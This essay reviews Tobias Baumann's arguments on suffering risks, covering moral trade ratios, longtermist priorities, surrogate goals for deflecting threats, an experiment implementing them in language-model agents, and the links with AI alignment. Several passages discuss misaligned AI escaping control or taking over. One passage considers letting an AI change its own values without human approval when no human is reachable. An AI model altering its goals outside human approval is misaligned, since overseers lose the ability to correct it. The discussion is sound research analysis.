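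Magnus Vinding offered two surveys as weak evidence that the public isn't so different. In Brian Tomasik's small, unrepresentative survey, more than 40% of respondents said they wouldn't burn for one minute in return for any number of extra happy years. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, roughly a third said a future civilisation should strive to "minimize suffering", more than chose any other goal. Neither survey asked how much happiness for some people would justify suffering for others, the question that matters for s-risks.

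Vollmer also objected that, on some suffering-focused views, most happy people would be better off dead if they had even a small chance of severe suffering later in life. Baumann agreed that this is a problem for some of these views, but not for all of them. One could, for example, value the happiness of people who exist without thinking it important to create more happy people.

Milder views about the importance of suffering make Baumann's position much easier to accept, but they also make it depend more on how much suffering and happiness the future will contain. If no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, optimism about the future hardly affects the priority of s-risks. With a trade ratio of 10, the future is bad on balance only if it contains more than one unit of suffering for every ten of happiness. Someone who accepts that ratio but expects less suffering can still focus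 on s-risks, but needs a reason to think they are unusually easy to reduce.

### Can anyone predictably change the far future?

People who share Baumann's values can still doubt that anything they do now will make a predictable difference in a thousand years. When someone asked Baumann in 2020 for the most likely reason, apart from ethics, that s-risks might not be worth working on, he answered that they may be too unlikely or too far off to do anything about yet.

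In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, he gives several reasons for that doubt. Later decisions will probably undo most of what we change now, and later generations will often be better placed to solve the problems. Each person's influence may also shrink as fast as the stakes grow. If N people share influence over the future equally, each controls 1/N of an outcome whose importance is proportional to N, so a larger future doesn't increase the impact any one person can have.

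Baumann thinks the last argument overlooks that we come before nearly everyone who will ever live, and so can influence them. If now is a poor time to act, people can save and invest money until better opportunities appear. As a middle course, he suggests trying to improve the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now, in the hope that the benefits last.

The FAQ gives four reasons for not leaving s-risks to later generations:

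- By the time an s-risk begins to materialise, society may already be on a course that nobody can change.
- Later generations will be better informed partly because they can build on earlier research.
- They may be able to prevent s-risks but not care enough, so it helps to start building a movement early.
- If there is a sufficient chance of smarter-than-human AI this century, people alive now may have unusual influence.

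The second reason justifies little beyond some early research. The third is open to the original objection, since a movement can fade or change its aims long before the danger arrives. But it does point to a weakness in relying on our successors. Baumann distinguishes futures that are bad for everyone from futures that only a minority who care about animals or artificial minds would consider bad. Later generations have good reason to prevent the first kind, but might tolerate the second, much as most people today tolerate factory farming.

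The other two reasons depend on lock-in, an event after which some feature of the world persists for a very long time. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, has a strong intuition that the effects of our actions "wash out", often within a few years. She accepts that advanced AI could change this. Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died, and AI might allow a dictator to live indefinitely. On the other hand, new technology has often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring a lot of it at once.

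Even a permanent change may not make today's work astronomically valuable. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, Vasco Grilo imagines that the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever. If the ban would have come anyway, campaigners deserve credit only for bringing it forward, which Grilo estimates they did by three to ten years. The same could be true of efforts to protect artificial minds. The best answer is that lock-in can impose a deadline. If whoever controls the first very powerful AI systems can permanently set how society treats such minds, a reform delayed by ten years may never happen. The timing of these systems therefore matters. In 2017 Baumann's argument needed only a sufficient chance that they would arrive this century. By May 2026 Hutchinson was citing the speed of AI progress as a reason why longtermists had already changed their priorities.

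### The move away from extinction

Hutchinson says that a decade ago longtermists very often concentrated on events that could kill everyone. Many now work on dangers that would leave humanity alive, such as extreme concentration of power. She gives three reasons. Aligning AI with human goals looks more promising than many people expected, because language models are fairly good at inferring what people want. AI is advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. And the American government is more hostile to safety legislation, and less respectful of the separation of powers, than she expected. She also suspects the shift is partly social, because the public finds dictatorship more plausible than extinction. She is unsure how far to follow the shift.

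MacAskill replied the next day that he puts the chance that some event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%. He puts the chance that some event by 2100 meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation at over 50%. The second figure is lower if we count only predictable effects, but he doesn't think it is low enough to change the comparison.

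The first figure is so small because MacAskill expects the human species to survive most AI takeovers, and expects the AI to settle space in essentially all of them. He also thinks that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable. These are quick personal estimates, and one commenter asked whether they allow for technologies of the next 75 years that could make it much easier to destroy the world.

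If MacAskill is roughly right, the contrast between s-risks and extinction is much weaker, and Baumann had some reason to suspect a false dichotomy. If there is a 1% chance that Earth-originating life never spreads, then by the earlier formula more is at stake in ending suffering than in removing that risk whenever the product of the two ratios is above 0.01. With an expected ratio of 0.01, a trade ratio just above 1 is enough, so this conclusion no longer requires strongly suffering-focused ethics. Human extinction would also be poor protection against astronomical suffering if something else is likely to settle space in our place.

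This doesn't make s-risks the top priority by default. An event that turned a great future into a merely pleasant one would count towards MacAskill's 50% without adding any suffering. People who used to disagree about survival can now disagree about whether to make good futures better or prevent terrible ones, and the moral trade ratio matters as much as before.

So far the shift has mainly benefited other causes. MacAskill surveyed participants at a summit on existential security in February 2026, and the 16 respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned AI second among nine areas. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems came seventh, and s-risks were not on the list under that name. Hutchinson doubts that concern about s-risks explains the new interest in power, because she thinks the strongest arguments for s-risks involve misaligned AI rather than human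 rulers. Baumann gives human rulers a larger role, and if he is right, keeping advanced AI out of a dictator's hands serves both his aims and MacAskill's.

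## Whether s-risks can be reduced, and what became of Baumann's proposals

In *S-risks: An introduction*, Baumann suggests three kinds of work to reduce s-risks. Narrow interventions build precautions into particular technologies, above all AI. Broad interventions improve values and institutions, so that later generations will use their power well even if we can't predict what that power will be. His examples of broad interventions include widening moral concern to animals and digital minds, preventing arms races through international cooperation, and reducing political polarisation. The third kind is researching which interventions work best and raising awareness of s-risks. Since nobody knows which work best, he thinks this might be the most effective step for now.

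Baumann also warns against trying to stop technological progress, because this would lead to zero-sum fights with everyone who wants the benefits. In a footnote, he limits the warning to unilateral attempts, since slower progress could be part of a political compromise. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives an example of such a fight, in which one group lobbies governments against space exploration to prevent suffering, while another, which wants to build a civilisation across the galaxy, lobbies for it. To the extent that their efforts cancel out, both groups waste their money and would do better to strike a deal.

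### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

Researchers have worked out one of the narrow proposals, surrogate goals, in particular detail. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob can therefore demand money and threaten to kill her if she refuses. To protect herself, Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and Alice survives even if she refuses and he carries out the threat. Baumann doubts that humans can change their goals like this, but designers could give such a goal to an AI that controls valuable resources.

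An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose Bob demands 10 units of money, carrying out either threat costs him 5, and Alice would lose 1,000 if she died. The table counts her losses only in terms of what she originally cared about.

| Bob's threat | Chance that Alice gives in | Bob's expected gain | Alice's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| To kill Alice | 70% | 5.5 | 307 |
| To make the sphere | 70% | 5.5 | 7 |
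| To make the sphere | 20% | −2 | 2 |
| To make the sphere | 90% | 8.5 | 9 |

If Alice responds to both threats in the same way, Bob does equally well with either, and she loses far less when he targets the sphere. If she mostly ignores threats against the sphere, Bob will go back to threatening her life. If she gives in to them too readily, extortion becomes more attractive and she can expect more threats. Baumann's ideal is therefore a "threatener-neutral" surrogate goal, which makes threats neither more nor less attractive. Exact neutrality gives Bob no reason to prefer threatening the sphere, so DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes an agent that cares slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one.

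The trick doesn't stop extortion, since Alice still loses money whenever she gives in. It can also fail in several ways:

- **Bob doesn't believe her.** Threats depend on what Bob thinks Alice wants. Once she really hates the sphere, she also has a reason to keep this secret, so it is easier to announce the change before making it.
- **Bob combines the threats.** He may threaten to make the sphere and also to kill her. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as hating larger spheres more, so that Bob can raise the stakes without adding a death threat.
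- **The goal interferes with ordinary life.** An AI that hates a common object would waste effort on preventing it. The object should be very rare, or the goal should become active only when somebody makes a threat, which requires a reliable way of telling threats from offers of trade.
- **Other people share the original goal.** Alice's relatives also want her to live. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a death threat still puts pressure on the whole family at once, while a threat about one sphere affects only one person.

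Neutrality is also hard to achieve when the two sides know different things. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a case in which only the threatener knows how much it would lose, for instance in reputation, by carrying out each threat. A surrogate goal that is neutral for one threatener may then be unattractive to another.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, objected that the solution undermines itself. An agent that truly cares about the sphere has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals, though he admits it isn't clear how to implement this.

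### Safe Pareto improvements

Baumann named surrogate goals and was the first to publish on them, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed it in unpublished work there in 2016. Baumann published his post on his own website in 2017, and the Center republished it in February 2018. The post was a runner-up for an AI alignment prize.

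*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) gave the more general theory. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have played, so they can agree to change the game without agreeing on who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, but never would, because swerving is always better for the second player.

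Before playing, the two sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the combination determines what they do in the real game and who pays whom. If the first player writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8 units, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar rules for the other combinations make every payoff half its old value plus 2.5. If both write "dare", each now loses only 2. Since all the payoffs change by the same formula, neither player has a new reason to be bolder or more timid.

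To see how often such agreements are possible, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Safe improvements were much more frequent and larger with payments than with earlier methods. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because there was more to bargain over. Because the games were random, the results don't show how often real conflicts would allow such a deal.

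DiGiovanni thinks it likely, but far from certain, that advanced AIs will use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement. Two AIs might each commit irrevocably to demanding 60% of some resource before either learns of the other's commitment. A party that expects any conflict to be harmless may also demand more, just as insured people may take more risks, and its opponents may then refuse to take part. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if an AI adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments.

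Sensible safety rules could also stop an AI from adopting surrogate goals. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could approve. DiGiovanni would allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human, and thinks it would add little risk. Developers may reasonably hesitate, since an AI could abuse any such exception.

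### A test in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a man's restaurant unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A model with the right surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

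They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. In the third, a model detected the surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and responded to the translation. Each step ran in a separate conversation, so the model that made the decision never saw that the original threat was harmless. The fourth used the same three steps with a model specially trained to translate.

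Fine-tuning came closest to reproducing the responses to ordinary threats, followed closely by the three-step method, while the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn without anyone making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. But GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

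The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind today's. They needed careful instructions to behave sensibly. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones.

More importantly, the experiment tests only how the target responds to threats. It shows that designers can make a model treat a harmless threat much like a harmful one when the only choices are to give in or refuse. No threatener chose between the two threats, so the experiment doesn't test whether a surrogate goal would deflect harmful threats or whether an opponent would believe the goal was real. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would come closer to testing deflection.

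### Keeping malevolent people out of power

Baumann's best-known broad proposal is to keep people with strongly psychopathic, narcissistic or sadistic traits out of positions of power. He and David Althaus made it in a 2020 post on reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors, which Baumann called his most-upvoted post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

According to the psychological argument in DiGiovanni's guide, sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) tend to occur together. People who want to cause suffering may therefore also be unusually good at manipulation and unusually keen on power.

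Screening candidates for high office would be the most direct remedy, but rare traits are hard to screen for. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test detects 8 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 107 people, 99 of whom would not be malevolent. Skilled manipulators would also be the most likely to fool the test, and a malevolent government could use it to exclude its rivals.

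Institutional safeguards don't require anyone to identify malevolent people. DiGiovanni mentions stable democracies, checks and balances inside AI companies, and better security against theft of their systems. These are also worthwhile for many other reasons. But the research he cites on malevolent personality traits doesn't show how much any safeguard would reduce the chance of an s-risk.

### Is AI alignment a better use of the same effort?

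Many people who worry about the long-term future already work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers or users intend. In Baumann's 2020 question-and-answer session, one participant cited an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. According to the participant's summary, Christiano mainly said that s-risks seem less tractable than alignment, but he was also somewhat enthusiastic about people working on them.

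DiGiovanni's guide gives a reason to think the opposite. It may be very hard to bring the chance of misalignment close to zero, whereas preventing the worst outcomes may require only rough control over an AI's goals and how it handles conflict. But this reasoning holds only if we know which outcomes to prevent, and s-risk researchers have to predict both advanced AI and its later effects on the world.

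Alignment work could prevent some s-risks. An AI that escapes human control might run vast numbers of simulations that suffer, because it doesn't care about them, or might fight destructive wars with other AIs. However, DiGiovanni doubts that more alignment work reliably reduces s-risks overall. A malevolent ruler could do more harm with an obedient AI than with an unreliable one, and an AI with ordinary human values might still neglect digital minds.

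Another danger is a "near miss". Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, but a small error might lead an AI trained to care about suffering to promote it. DiGiovanni cites a harmless precedent at OpenAI, where a bug made a language model maximise the outputs that people had rated poorly instead of minimising them.

Even a rare near miss could matter a great deal. Suppose an indifferent AI would cause one unit of suffering and a near miss would cause 100. If alignment work cut the chance of an indifferent AI from 20% to 10% but raised the chance of a near miss from 0.1% to 0.2%, expected suffering would stay at 0.3 units. These figures are made up, and nobody has reliable ones. Companies would also try to align their systems even if everyone concerned about s-risks stopped helping, which makes the effect of a few extra researchers even harder to estimate.

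The overlap is a good reason for alignment researchers to keep s-risks in mind. They understand how AI systems work and are likely to be the first to notice when a specific safeguard becomes practical. The people who first studied s-risks chose the subject because of how bad the outcomes would be, not because they had the technical skills to prevent them. Most alignment researchers might sensibly carry on as before, while a few look for designs in which a small error couldn't produce an AI whose goal is to create suffering.

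Broad interventions can backfire as well. DiGiovanni warns that people who care more about digital minds might create more of them, some with miserable lives. Nobody has measured the effect of any intervention, narrow or broad, on the probability of an s-risk. The available evidence is about intermediate steps, such as how a model responds to a threat, and the link between those steps and a better future is conjecture.

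### Who took up the essays?

Baumann's clearest influence is on research into surrogate goals. Oesterheld and colleagues cite his post as a source of the idea they test, and *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), a theoretical paper on safe improvements, cites it too. DiGiovanni also credits threatener-neutrality as an inspiration for one of his concepts. But Oesterheld had the original idea and has remained central to the research, so this is more a shared line of work than an example of Baumann's essays persuading outsiders.

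The beginner's guide, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, takes its division of s-risks into incidental, agential and natural from Baumann's 2018 typology, and its three premises partly from his 2020 essay. It takes its definition of s-risks from Althaus and Gloor, and cites the 2017 introduction only for a point about technological progress.

The introduction had a more direct influence on a popular explainer video by the YouTube channel Rational Animations. Liu and Writer wrote the script and posted it on the forum LessWrong. They say the introduction inspired their scenarios, which include galaxies under warring tyrants, factory farms on innumerable planets, and a suffering program copied onto billions of computers. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, a later forum post, still recommends the introduction to newcomers.

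Baumann expanded the argument into a book, *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), which Rozas reviewed the following year. Liu and Writer report that in the book he considers the total odds of an s-risk quite significant.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, published a profile of s-risks in 2022. It now lists them among its "emerging priorities", alongside the moral status of digital minds, rather than among its "core problems", which include extreme concentration of power. The subject therefore has a place in effective altruism, but the listing alone doesn't show that Baumann's essays put it there.

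### Are s-risks still neglected?

Baumann's claim that few people work on s-risks still looks right if we count only organisations devoted to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, one of the two he recommends, was trying to raise the last $400,000 of its target budget for 2026. An organisation that treats this as a major appeal is small compared with the AI industry it hopes to influence.

The count is larger if it includes people who reduce s-risks for other reasons, such as those who try to prevent dictatorship, reduce polarisation or help AI systems cooperate. DiGiovanni's guide acknowledges that this overlap can make the problem less neglected than it appears. Surrogate goals are more clearly neglected, because few people without a special interest in threats between AIs would think to work on them.

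MacAskill's summit survey did not list s-risks by name, but low attention doesn't by itself mean that easy opportunities remain. If people overlook s-risks because the subject is unpleasant and abstract, as Baumann suspects, an extra researcher could achieve a lot. But if people have considered s-risks and found nothing useful to do, as Christiano's reported view partly suggests, one more researcher will probably have the same difficulty.
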